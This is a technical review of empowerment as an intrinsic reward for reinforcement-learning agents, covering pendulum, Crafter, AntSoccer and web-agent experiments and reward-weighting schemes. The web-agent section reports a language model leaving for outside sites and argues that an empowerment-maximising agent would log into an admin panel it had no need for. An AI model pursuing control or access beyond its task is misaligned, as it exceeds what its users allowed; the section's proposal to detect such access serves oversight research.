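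Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, described stabilisation and empowerment as objectives that coincide, and used this to test estimators. Their method learns a matrix for each state that converts a sequence of actions into a predicted change, then computes empowerment from the matrix with a formula like the one above. They compared it with two estimators based on lower bounds, including the 2017 method. All three kept a ball in the middle of a box, but only the new method consistently balanced the pendulum. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2017 report, but it does show that an agent with poor or unstable estimates of empowerment can miss a goal even when that goal is the most empowered state.

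The new method also swung up a pendulum that the agent saw only as small images. On a cart with a pole attached, an agent using the method learned about as fast as one rewarded directly for keeping the pole near vertical, and eventually performed about as well. Zhao and colleagues needed a horizon of 64 steps for a simulated one-legged robot. The robot stayed standing for a full 200-step episode, while one that acted at random fell over. But the standard reward for this robot also increases with forward speed, and Zhao and colleagues expected their agent to balance on the spot.

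### Crossing a windy bridge

All of this work except the 2017 paper computes open-loop empowerment, in which the agent commits to each sequence of actions in advance. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) demonstrate a problem with this using their "Windy Bridge" world, where a narrow strip of land on the left leads over a three-cell bridge to open ground on the right. On each move, the wind may blow the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and an agent that falls off the bridge dies. Most fixed sequences of moves across the bridge end in the water, so open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge, and an agent on the left that follows rising empowerment never crosses.

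Process empowerment replaces fixed sequences with policies that react to what happens on the way:

E_PR(s₀) = max over policies of I(S_{T+1}; S₁…S_T, A₀…A_T | s₀)

Because these policies can correct for the wind, process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge and leads the agent to the open side. The gap between the two measures grows as the wind gets stronger.

Whether crossing the bridge counts as success depends on what the designer wants. If the charger is on the narrow strip, an agent using the old measure stays near it, while one using the improved measure crosses a dangerous bridge away from it. A more accurate estimate of control can therefore make the agent worse at the task.

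In two further experiments, a simple controller, which Tiomkin and colleagues call an oracle, determined where the agent was going, and empowerment helped keep it out of trouble. In the first, the oracle pushed the agent to the right along a hallway but did not account for a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. At each step the agent followed either the oracle or its own empowerment, according to a fixed probability, unless noise moved it at random. Without noise, both open-loop and process empowerment steered it round the obstacle. When noise took over one step in five, only process empowerment still did. In the second, the oracle sometimes pushed the agent off a circular racetrack. When noise took over one step in four, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely, while process empowerment still worked.

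Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is flawed because it counts what the agent observes along the way, including the effects of noise, as part of its influence on the outcome. An agent that drifts at random and can't steer would still score above zero over several steps, because its position halfway helps predict its position at the end. A purer version would leave out the observations, but nobody has found a comparable algorithm for it. The method is also limited to discrete worlds so far, so nobody has tried it on a continuous pendulum.

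Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extended empowerment to several agents at once. A pair of agents joined by a tendon developed characteristic forms of organisation, as did a simulated flock. Here too, the behaviour emerges from the dynamics and may or may not be what somebody wanted.

### Moving the goal to the bottom

Suppose the designer wants the pendulum to hang still, as a crane operator wants a load to. The pendulum already hangs still, so the best policy is to leave the motor off, which earns a return of 100 at γ = 0.99 with a reward of 1 for each step at rest. The empowered agent swings the pendulum up as before and earns almost nothing, because its objective doesn't depend on the reward. RMAX would need to explore first, but it would then learn to leave the motor off.

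Jung and colleagues concede that their agent wouldn't hold the pendulum at an oblique angle, even one the motor could sustain. Holding it 20 degrees from upright, for example, takes 3.4 of the motor's 5 newton-metres. They argue that such a target seems unnatural "if nothing else is specified in the task". That is a fair defence of empowerment as a default, but it doesn't apply when a designer has specified a goal.

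They also note that the agent has to stay "alive" in all of their successful examples. A bicycle keeps all its options while it is upright and loses them when it falls. Empowerment should remain a good guide where failure removes options and success means carrying on. This covers a lot of what people want from vehicles and legged robots, but not where they should go. The simulated bicycle's state includes only its lean, its handlebar angle and how fast each is changing, with no position or heading, so the agent couldn't have been trying to get anywhere.

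There is also no theory of how far this agreement between empowerment and the goal extends. In the published version of their analysis, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) say it is still unclear how well empowerment works as a general motive, and that most of the evidence comes from simulated case studies.

A taxi simulation in Jung and colleagues' paper falls between survival tasks and tasks with an arbitrary destination. The taxi moves on a five-by-five grid and has to collect a passenger at one of four places and deliver them to another. Three-step empowerment is higher near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is aboard, near the destination, because in both places the taxi can do something it can't do elsewhere. A designer would mark these same places as subgoals. But Jung and colleagues only mapped the empowerment values and didn't run an agent. Picking up the passenger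 removes the option that raised empowerment there, so a greedy agent might prefer to wait beside them. Empowerment is higher near the destination partly because delivery returns the taxi to the centre of the grid with a new passenger to collect. If delivery ended the run instead, the agent would have a reason to keep driving around with the passenger on board.

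## What empowered agents do in Crafter and AntSoccer

Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft, gives an agent much more to do than balancing a pendulum does. The player can gather materials, make tools, eat, drink, sleep, and fight zombies and skeletons. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained agents to maximise empowerment in Crafter and in simulated robot worlds where earlier methods had struggled. The agents received no reward but did many things that look purposeful. Some of that purpose came from the researchers, who chose which variables the agents used to compute empowerment.

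### Two policies that take turns

The method, Skills Estimate Empowerment, implements the pairing of two policies described earlier. A skill policy learns a recognisably different behaviour for each label z, and a seeking policy learns to reach states from which the skills are easiest to tell apart.

The seeking policy and the skill policy have to be trained together. Crafter has too many states for an agent to learn skills from each of them first, and the seeking policy has nothing to learn from until the agent has some skills. Both policies therefore act in every episode. In the robot worlds, the seeking policy acts for 100 steps, then the agent draws a label at random and the skill policy acts for 300. In Crafter, the second stage lasts up to 900 steps. The agent practises its skills in the places the seeking policy reaches, and the seeking policy learns which of those places suit the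 skills. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, the agents still learned skills, but the seeking policy no longer travelled reliably to useful places.

Call the state at the moment of the switch s₀. As before, a classifier q tries to name the label, here from s₀ and a later state s′. At each step the skill policy receives

r = (1 − γ) log₂ [ q(z | s₀, s′) / p(z) ]

which is positive when the outcome gives the label away. Let V(s₀, z) be the expected discounted sum of these rewards for label z. Then

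average over z of V(s₀, z) ≤ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≤ E_pot(s₀)

The first inequality is the earlier classifier bound, applied across the steps of an episode. The second holds because potential empowerment is a maximum over all possible skills. At each step, the seeking policy's reward is an estimate of the left-hand side for the current state, computed from eight random labels.

Suppose the agent has four skills, and each reliably takes it from a certain doorway to a different room. Its empowerment at the doorway is about 2 bits. In a locked cupboard, all four skills leave the agent inside, so its empowerment is zero. The seeking policy learns to go to the doorway and stay there.

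Ji and colleagues prove that alternately refitting the classifier and improving the skills never reduces the control the skills exert, if the classifier is perfect and each improvement is exact. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet these conditions. V is also a network's estimate, so it can be too high, and the seeking policy may then settle where the agent has less control than estimated.

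### Seven or eight achievements out of 22

Crafter measures progress by a list of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond or defeating a zombie. Ji and colleagues used the list only for evaluation. In Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of the game, their agents consistently unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per episode, counting both stages.

The best earlier result reported for a method without external reward is about 5.5, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Its agents seek out states with unpredictable futures, because their reward is high where the states that follow are spread widely over states they have already visited. Empowerment also favours varied futures, but only if someone who knew the agent's choice of skill could predict them.

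The comparison between the two methods is imprecise. The text of *Scaling Empowered Agents* gives a billion training steps for both, but its list of settings gives two billion. That figure leaves out the simulation used to train the classifier, in which the method copies the game and tries fresh skills from the copy. This simulation adds 0.9 steps for every step counted.

Agents trained on the achievements do far better. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with a standard learning algorithm, giving it a reward of 1 the first time it completed each achievement in an episode and adding or subtracting 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. After a billion steps, the agent averaged 90% of the highest possible reward, or roughly 20 achievements. By contrast, the empowered agent completed a randomly chosen achievement in about one episode out of three.

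It's also unclear how much of the agents' success is due to empowerment. The classifier's full score for a label includes a term that compares that label with the others, and without this term the average of V is no longer a lower bound on empowerment. Because the term discourages exploration, Ji and colleagues left it out for the first 30% of training and then phased it in. Agents trained with it from the start unlocked far fewer achievements. Those that never used it unlocked more than nine, the most of the three groups, even though their seeking policy wasn't maximising an estimate of empowerment.

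### Tools, shelter and survival

In one episode the paper analyzes, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From there, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, sleep and defeat an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe the first stage as accruing empowerment and the second as spending it.

It makes sense that the agents made tools, because they computed empowerment over their inventory. Suppose an agent beside a crafting table can only try to make things. If it has no wood, its crafting actions do nothing, so only one inventory is possible and its empowerment is zero. If it has enough wood for one tool, it can make a sword, make a pickaxe or keep the wood, so three inventories are possible and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. A pickaxe then lets it collect stone, which makes further tools possible.

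As with the predator earlier, staying alive helps because a dead agent can't change its inventory. The agents learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive. These agents learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

Most strikingly, agents early in training built "houses" of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues interpret this as defence, which is plausible, but placing a plant or a table also changes the inventory, so an agent might do it with no enemy nearby. The paper shows selected episodes from all five training runs but doesn't report how often the agents built or whether the houses kept them alive.

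### The same ant with and without a reason to go to the ball

AntSoccer shows most clearly how the choice of sensed variables affects an empowered agent. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, moves around a walled arena containing a ball that it can kick. The state has 42 variables, including the ant's joint angles and the positions of the ant and the ball. Ji and colleagues trained agents with two different sets of sensed variables.

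When empowerment was computed over all 42 variables, the seeking policy walked the ant to the middle of the arena and kept it there, and the skills then moved the ant in different directions. The agent didn't need the ball, because each place the ant could walk to was already a distinguishable outcome. Like the agent on the five-by-five grid, it preferred the middle because being near a wall limits where it can go next.

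Computing empowerment over the ball's two coordinates alone meant that walking around no longer counted unless it moved the ball. The seeking policy went to the ball, and the skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions. Only the classifier was restricted to these coordinates. The policies still received all 42 variables, which the ant needs to walk.

The agents' destinations are weak evidence of how the two versions differ. The ball started at the centre of the arena in the second version and 1.5 metres past it in the first, so both agents ended up in nearly the same place. The ant also started closer to the centre in the second version. The skills are better evidence, because in one version the ant spreads out over the arena and in the other the ball does. Starting the ball in a corner would be a clearer test. The first agent should still go to the middle, while the second should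 fetch the ball and bring it out, because a ball in a corner can move in only a few directions.

In symbols, let g(s) be the sensed part of a state. The agent seeks states with a high value of

E_g(s₀) = max over π of I(Z; g(S₊) | s₀)

Leaving variables out can't add bits, because part of a state can't contain more information about the label than the whole state does, but it can change which states score highest. The designer's interest in the ball therefore affects the ranking through g, even though the formula contains no reward.

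Ji and colleagues made the same kind of choice in their other worlds, including BuilderBench, where a robot gripper can move three blocks:

| World | Sensed variables | What the seeking policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 | Walks to the middle of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | Ball's position (2) | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
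| BuilderBench | Positions of three blocks (9) | Moves the gripper behind the blocks | Knock the blocks in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | Inventory (12) | Gathers materials and makes tools | Make more tools, mine and build |

In Crafter, they left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over these would include skills for making the agent less healthy. This is sensible, but it also brings the objective closer to the game's own list of achievements. Sixteen of the 22 achievements consist of gaining or using up an inventory item. The other six are drinking, waking up, eating a cow, eating a plant, defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton. An agent that learns to vary its inventory as much as possible will therefore unlock achievements along the way, which may explain part of its lead over the earlier method.

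### A ball that never goes into the net

A designer can make the ball matter to an agent by choosing which variables it senses, but this choice doesn't specify where the ball should be. Suppose the designer adds a net at the north end of the arena and wants the ball in it. An agent that senses the ball's position will keep the ball in places from which the agent can send it in many directions, and the inside of a net is one of the worst places for that.

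The designer could try a narrower sensor that reads 1 when the ball is in the net and 0 otherwise. Empowerment would then be at most 1 bit, and it would be highest where the ant can reliably choose whether to score. A policy that seeks empowerment would take the ball to the mouth of the goal and wait there. If the ant can't get the ball back out of the net, scoring would reduce its empowerment to zero.

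If the skill policy then took over with two equally likely skills, one for scoring and one for missing, the ball would go in half the time. For it to go in every time, somebody has to prefer scoring to missing and choose the scoring skill. A later design is based on this idea.

### Staying with whatever is easiest to control

If nobody restricts the sensed variables, an agent may fix on something easy to control but useless. Ji and colleagues warn that it can score highly by disturbing variables that are "controllable but meaningless". Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argues that such an agent could stay in a small area with many states to switch between.

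Suppose a workshop robot driven by empowerment can reach either a combination lock or a valve within its horizon, but not both. The lock has three wheels with ten digits each, so the robot can set it in 1,000 ways, which gives 9.97 bits of empowerment. The valve can only be open or closed, which gives 1 bit. The robot goes to the lock, even if the valve controls the building's water and the lock isn't attached to anything. A designer could send the robot to the valve by restricting the sensed variables to the valve, but that requires the same knowledge of the task as writing a reward.

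Ji and colleagues argue for this danger but don't report an agent that settled beside a worthless object. They did observe a related failure involving an agent's own body. In one version of their method, they trained the classifier only on fresh skills that started from copies of states the agent had reached. The classifier received all 42 of the ant's variables and learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, so the estimated empowerment was high even though the ant barely moved.

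Two features of the main method discourage this. The first is noise added to the states that the classifier sees, so that a skill has to change the state by more than the noise. The second is a restriction on how the classifier scores a label:

score = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s)] / 0.1

Here φ is a learned summary of the state. A skill scores well only if it keeps moving φ in the skill's own direction, which a twitch doesn't do. When Ji and colleagues replaced this formula with a more flexible network, the ant's estimated empowerment rose, but it covered less of the arena. In AntSoccer, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 cells instead of 539.

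The AntSoccer agent stays beside an object it can easily control. This counts as a success because the researchers had chosen the ball.

### People playing without a score

There is still reason to expect empowered agents to do well on average. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) say in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that empowerment leads an agent to the causal relations it can best control, "whether or not those outcomes are rewarding". They expect these relations to be useful for many later goals. A child who discovers that a stick moves other objects can later use one to fetch something out of reach. This argument resembles the defence of waiting in the centre of the grid, except that the agent gains a useful skill rather than a useful position.

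In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between empowerment and achievement in people. They analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged at least eight, who played a slightly simplified Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did but saw no score and were given no objective. Those with higher empowerment unlocked more achievements, as did those with higher entropy, which measures the variety of states a player visited. The same was not true of information gain, which measures how much new experience a player gathered per step. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily.

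The way Lidayan and colleagues computed empowerment may account for part of this correlation. They described each state by what the player was facing, the inventory and any gain in status such as health or food. For every state they computed one-step empowerment from the player's own experience, treating untried actions as uninformative, and added up the results. A player who makes a first pickaxe unlocks an achievement and also enters states with a new inventory, each of which can add to the total. The same action can therefore raise both the number of achievements and the empowerment total, whatever the player's motive.

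The study also compared people with artificial agents, none of which was trained on empowerment. An agent that sought novelty and an agent rewarded for achievements ended up with similar empowerment, but the rewarded agent did better on most measures of exploration than the agents without that reward.

Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what the players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who talked about goals in a larger share of their remarks, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is tiny and the analysis exploratory, but the result suggests the more successful children were setting themselves goals. Their empowerment could have grown because they pursued those goals.

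### Language models using websites

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner proposed empowerment as a measure of general ability that needs no hand-written tests in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025). Their method converts what an agent reads and does into lists of numbers, then estimates how much the agent's actions reveal about its later observations. They applied it to four language models from 2024 and 2025 doing tasks on simulated websites. They did not give the estimator the tasks or the scores.

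On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment earned higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth site, a shop, showed no such relationship. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment there of the three OpenAI models (0.69 bits, against 0.50 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini) but completed 24 of the 187 tasks, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 29. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty in the shop was reasoning about prices, not navigating the site. Across all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39, although simpler measures of variety in an agent's behaviour did worse.

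Some of the failures resemble the robot at the lock. In a test on a copy of Reddit, one model left for outside websites in 40% of its runs. It got a high empowerment score because it visited many different pages, but it did badly on its tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models passed at most 7% of tasks, the weaker ones scored higher on empowerment because they invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages. So researchers have observed high empowerment through irrelevant control in agents that were trying and failing to do a task, but not in agents trained to seek empowerment.

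Empowerment was also high at moments that matter for security. In another experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits per run when it typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones (true empowerment can't be negative, but this estimate can). Song and colleagues suggest using high empowerment to detect an agent that is gaining access it shouldn't have. An agent trained to maximise empowerment would have a reason to log in even if its task didn't require it.

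### From average ability to one assigned task

Song and colleagues back up their measurements with a theorem, which they adapt from earlier work on assistants. In simplified form it says that, for a discount factor close to 1,

√E_eff ≤ (k/e) J

where J is the agent's expected return averaged over all possible reward functions, together with a bonus for varied actions. The number k measures how consistently the agent chooses actions that serve its reward, and e is about 2.718. A highly empowered agent must therefore have a high average J.

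The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that all possible reward functions are equally likely. The average return can be high even if the return on one particular reward is close to zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success on the task a designer has in mind. It also assumes that the agent knows its reward and tends to act on it. In the experiments, each language model was likewise given its task in a prompt, but an agent that only maximises empowerment receives no task.

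Suppose one agent in the five-by-five grid can go to any of the 25 cells on request, while another can go to only five. If each uses its behaviours equally often, the first has an effective empowerment of 4.64 bits and the second has 2.32 bits. When asked to go to a random cell, the first always succeeds and the second succeeds one time in five, so empowerment correctly predicts which agent is more capable.

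Suppose the charger is in a random cell and neither agent is told where. If each picks one of its behaviours at random, the first ends up on the charger one time in 25. The second has a behaviour that ends on the charger in only one case out of five, and it then picks that behaviour one time in five, so its chance is also one in 25. The first agent's wider repertoire gives it no advantage until it is told where to go.

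## Adding external reward and empowerment in one objective

The most direct way to give an empowerment-driven agent a goal is to add the task's reward to its empowerment and have it maximise the sum. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, worked out the mathematics of such a sum and tried it on simulated robots. The robots often learned faster at first. But as long as empowerment has any weight in the sum, the policy that maximises it may not be the best one for the task.

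### Two weights and an inverse model

In the joint objective, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ α R(sₜ, aₜ) + β log₂ ( p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Here R(s, a) is the external reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor. The weights α and β, which can't be negative, set how much reward and empowerment count. With β = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with α = 0 the agent ignores the task. The policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). The last symbol, p(a | s′, s), is the probability that the agent took action a, given that it moved from s to s′. Leibfried and colleagues call p the inverse dynamics model because it goes from the outcome back to the action. (They use natural logarithms. Base 2 keeps the unit in bits and only rescales β.)

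As in the classifier bound described earlier, the logarithm measures how much an outcome reveals about the agent's choice, here a single action. Its average over actions and outcomes is I(A; S′ | s) under the agent's current policy, which is effective empowerment over one step. Because the agent adds up these terms over time, it also has a reason to move to places where it can have more control later.

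### A bonus that depends on the policy

Algorithms for ordinary decision problems rely on a principle named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of a state, V(s), is the best return the agent can expect from there, and it satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′) ]

An agent that knows the dynamics can start with V(s) = 0 everywhere and apply this equation repeatedly until the values settle. The method works because R(s, a) is a fixed number.

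The empowerment bonus changes with the agent's policy. An agent that chooses between two rooms at random gets one bit per choice. If it decides the right-hand room is better and always goes there, the bonus drops to zero, because its arrival no longer reveals anything about a choice. The best policy and the inverse model depend on each other, so the algorithm has to find a consistent pair.

Under the joint objective, the best policy usually picks its actions partly at random, because the empowerment term is zero in any state where the agent always takes the same action. An ordinary decision problem, by contrast, always has a best policy that involves no chance when the agent knows its state.

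### Two nested loops

The algorithm of Leibfried and colleagues keeps a value V(s) for every state, starting from zero. For each state, an inner loop finds the best action probabilities given the current values. This loop is an extension of the Arimoto–Blahut iteration for computing empowerment, and it alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the inverse model from the current policy: q(a | s′, s) = p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ p(s′ | s, a′) π(a′ | s), where the sum runs over all actions a′.
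2. Give each action the weight w(a) = 2 to the power of (α/β) R(s, a) + average of [ log₂ q(a | s′, s) + (γ/β) V(s′) ], then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. These are the new probabilities.

Once the probabilities settle, the outer loop sets V(s) = β log₂ Σ w(a), moves on to the next state, and repeats the whole procedure with the new values.

In the earlier example with two rooms, actions 1 and 2 both lead to the left room, and action 3 leads to the right one. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 for going right, sets α = β = 1, and ends the run after one choice, so that V(s′) = 0. The inner loop starts with a probability of 1/3 for each action. An agent in the left room is equally likely to have taken action 1 or 2, so q is 1/2 for both. An agent in the right room must have taken action 3, so q is 1. The weights are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 2, and rescaling gives probabilities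 of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Another pass produces the same numbers, so the loop stops. The value is log₂ 3 = 1.58, made up of 0.67 in expected reward and 0.92 bits of mutual information between the action and the room. The agent goes right two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time under empowerment alone and every time under reward alone.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Leibfried and colleagues prove that for any bounded reward and any fixed weights there is exactly one set of optimal values. They also prove that the algorithm converges to these values, because each pass of the outer loop shrinks the largest possible error by a factor of γ. To bring the error below ε, it is enough to run

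log_γ ( ε (1 − γ) / η ) passes, with η = α max |R| + β log₂ |A|

where |A| is the number of actions. With γ = 0.95, rewards of at most 2 and no weight on empowerment, for example, 162 passes bring every value to within 0.01 of the optimum. The proofs assume that the inner loop has converged too, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of iterations.

The values are unique, but more than one policy can achieve them. In the two-room example, the agent could drop action 1 and take action 2 a third of the time without changing its score. More importantly, the theorems are about the sum of reward and empowerment, so they don't guarantee the best return on the task. The agent in the example collects the reward only two times in three, and further computation would not change this because the agent has already reached the exact optimum of its objective.

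### From one corner of a grid to the other

Leibfried and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 16-by-16 grid with a goal in the lower left that gives a reward of 2. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay where it is, every move succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. They mapped the state value V(s) for weights ranging from pure empowerment (α = 0, β = 1) to pure reward (α = 1, β = 0).

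Under pure empowerment, values are highest in the upper right, where the agent can reach many cells, and lowest near corners and in dead ends. Under pure reward, they are highest beside the goal and fall with distance from it. The high values therefore move from one side of the grid to the other across the series.

The maps also show that one-step empowerment can distinguish one open cell from another when it is added up over time. A single step isn't enough, because an agent away from the walls can always reach nine cells, which gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. To get the full 3.17 bits, the agent has to choose among all nine moves at random, and if it does this near a wall, it will soon end up against the wall.

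A second grid has two rooms joined by a door, and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives +1, and moves go as intended only one time in five. When the agent maximizes only empowerment, the values are high in the middle of each room and in the doorway but low at the goal, because arriving there ends the run. The same effect appeared on the five-by-five grid. The experiments show that the method can represent the whole range of trade-offs, but they map values and don't report how often an agent with intermediate weights reached the goal.

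### Paying for choices or for position

Leibfried and colleagues built two learning algorithms for environments with too many states to list in a table. In an actor-critic algorithm, one neural network (the actor) chooses actions, and others (the critics) estimate how good those actions are.

*Empowered actor-critic* maximises the joint objective. Besides the actor and its critics, it trains an inverse model and a network that predicts the next state. It needs the prediction because it learns from stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. To score an action that the current policy would take instead, it has to estimate where that action would have led.

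*Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment* trains a separate policy on empowerment alone. For each state s, it calculates how many bits this policy's actions would send to the next state. That number, b(s), becomes a bonus for the main agent, which maximises

Σ γᵗ [ α R(sₜ, aₜ) + β b(sₜ) ]

The main agent's policy doesn't affect b(s), so once the separate policy has finished learning, the main agent faces an ordinary decision problem. In practice, though, both policies learn at the same time from the same stored experience.

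The two algorithms distort behaviour in different ways. If both rooms in the two-room example offer the same options afterwards, the separate bonus is equal in both, and an agent using it always goes right and collects the full reward. Under the joint objective, the agent still goes left a third of the time, because it earns bits by varying its choice. If the agent can instead reach four different places from the left room, while the right room is a dead end, the separate bonus is 2 bits larger for the left room. An agent using that bonus then goes left every time if 2β is greater than α (ignoring discounting). Adding a separate bonus to the reward also produced the reward thresholds on the five-by-five grid.

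### Robots that learned faster at first

Leibfried and colleagues ran their main test in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is a standard benchmark for control. The tasks included balancing and swinging up pendulums and controlling a one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds. The strongest competitor was soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward. The other two were DDPG and PPO, both standard algorithms.

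On the three pendulum tasks, both empowered algorithms learned faster at first than all the competitors. Empowered actor-critic also had a clear early advantage on the ant, and adding the separate bonus to soft actor-critic improved learning on the hopper and the humanoid. By the end of training, empowered actor-critic had beaten DDPG and PPO on every task except the hopper, but it was not consistently better than soft actor-critic, and the separate bonus did not always improve soft actor-critic either. DDPG is missing from the ant results because it failed to learn there. The main graphs show the best average reward so far, which can't fall, but the paper also plots the ordinary averages.

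Leibfried and colleagues did not find the mixed results surprising, because reward and empowerment partly conflict when a task gives high rewards in states with little empowerment and low rewards in states with a lot. This explanation is plausible, and the charger in the corner is an example, but they did not measure how reward and empowerment were related on each robot task.

Another possible reason is that soft actor-critic already does something similar. Its bonus is the entropy of the agent's actions, and Leibfried and colleagues show that their objective reduces to soft actor-critic's if a uniform distribution replaces the inverse model. The difference matters when several actions have the same effect. In the two-room example, an entropy bonus with the same weight treats actions 1 and 2 as separate options, so the agent goes right only half the time instead of two times in three. But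 in a deterministic world with a finite set of actions that all have different results, the two objectives have the same best policy. Robots with continuous movements are more complicated, but empowerment adds less wherever different movements have clearly different results.

One way to reduce the conflict is to make the empowerment term depend on the task. In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimate which of a robot's actions affect the reward, give those actions more weight, and compute empowerment from the reweighted actions. A robot arm that has to knock a ball into a goal should then gain less from well-controlled movements unrelated to scoring. Unlike the original measure, this one can change when the designer changes the reward. Cao and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed existing ones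 across 39 control tasks. But the method also creates extra training data by swapping irrelevant details between recorded experiences, so the overall results don't show how much empowerment contributed.

### Why a fixed weight leaves a permanent bias

The exact optimum depends only on the ratio of β to α. In the two-room example with α = 1, the agent goes right two times in three at β = 1, four times in five at β = 0.5, and about 999 times in 1,000 at β = 0.1. The error shrinks as β falls but disappears only at β = 0.

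There is a limit to how much return the agent can lose. On the combined score, its policy does at least as well as the best policy for the task, so it must make up any lost reward in bits. A choice among |A| actions carries at most log₂ |A| bits. The regret can therefore be no more than

(β/α) × log₂ |A| / (1 − γ)

With nine actions, γ = 0.99 and a ratio of 1 to 100, this limit comes to about 3.2. That is negligible if the agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100. But if the task gives a single reward of 1 at the end, the agent could fail completely and still be within the limit. In continuous worlds, the number of bits may have no upper limit. Leibfried and colleagues capped their separate bonus at 20.

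The designer also has no natural unit for comparing the two quantities. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the task unchanged but makes empowerment count for a tenth as much relative to reward. Leibfried and colleagues chose α = 10 and β = 0.1 after initial experiments on two tasks, a double pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah, and used these weights for all the other tasks. A ratio that suits a pendulum may not suit a humanoid, because the humanoid's rewards differ in scale and in how they relate to empowerment.

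The right weight probably changes during training too. Leibfried and colleagues expected empowerment to help most at the beginning, when the policy is poor. Once the agent knows how to earn the reward, the empowerment bonus helps less but distorts the best policy as much as before. They therefore thought the most promising approach was to change the balance between reward and empowerment over time, which they hoped would improve final performance, but they did not test this themselves.

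### Changing the weight during training

Fixed weights are still used. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a weighted sum with a single coefficient as a common way to combine intrinsic and external reward. Several recent methods vary the weight, but most of them use intrinsic rewards other than empowerment.

The simplest schedule switches from empowerment to external reward. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), an agent first trains with empowerment as its only reward, then takes the resulting policy into a task with the same dynamics and an external reward. The weight on an internal reward can also rise before it falls. *ICPO* (2025), which rewards a model partly according to the probabilities it assigns to its own responses, increases the weight of this signal over the first 40% of training and then lowers it steadily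 to its minimum. The reasoning is that improbable responses worth learning from are hard to identify early in training, while those that remain late in training may be noise.

The closest test of what Leibfried and colleagues proposed is *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, October 2026). It estimates empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour, without letting the agent act. It then freezes the estimate and uses it as a bonus to guide an agent that has to reach assigned goals and otherwise gets no reward until it arrives. The weight of the bonus falls linearly to zero by halfway through training, so empowerment does not permanently bias the objective.

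Garg and colleagues also changed what the bonus measures. They warn that simply adding empowerment to the reward can keep an agent from leaving highly empowered states. So they train a network B(s, a) to predict the highest empowerment anywhere on the path that contains a given step, before or after it. The policy maximises

f(s, a, g) + β B(s, a) + a bonus for varied actions

where f estimates how likely the action is to lead to the goal g. An agent that has visited a junction in a maze keeps the credit after it walks on into a dead end. The same device suits a robot arm that has to move a cube. Estimated empowerment falls when the arm lifts the cube, because the gripper has to stay closed to keep hold of it, but the agent doesn't lose credit for lifting.

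The bonus improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and recorded data, each run with five seeds, and made little difference in the other four. It helped on the cube task and in two kinds of maze. It did not help in AntSoccer, where the ant has to reach a ball and then push it to an assigned place, even though estimated empowerment was highest around the ball.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate the benefit of the bonus a little. For each combination, Garg and colleagues tried starting weights of 3, 10 and 30 and reported the best result, while the agent without a bonus had no comparable setting to adjust. On the cube task, a weight of 10 worked best and a weight of 3 barely helped. They say that lowering the weight during training gave better results than holding it constant, but their detailed comparisons vary only the starting weight, so it is hard to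 tell how much of the gain came from lowering it.

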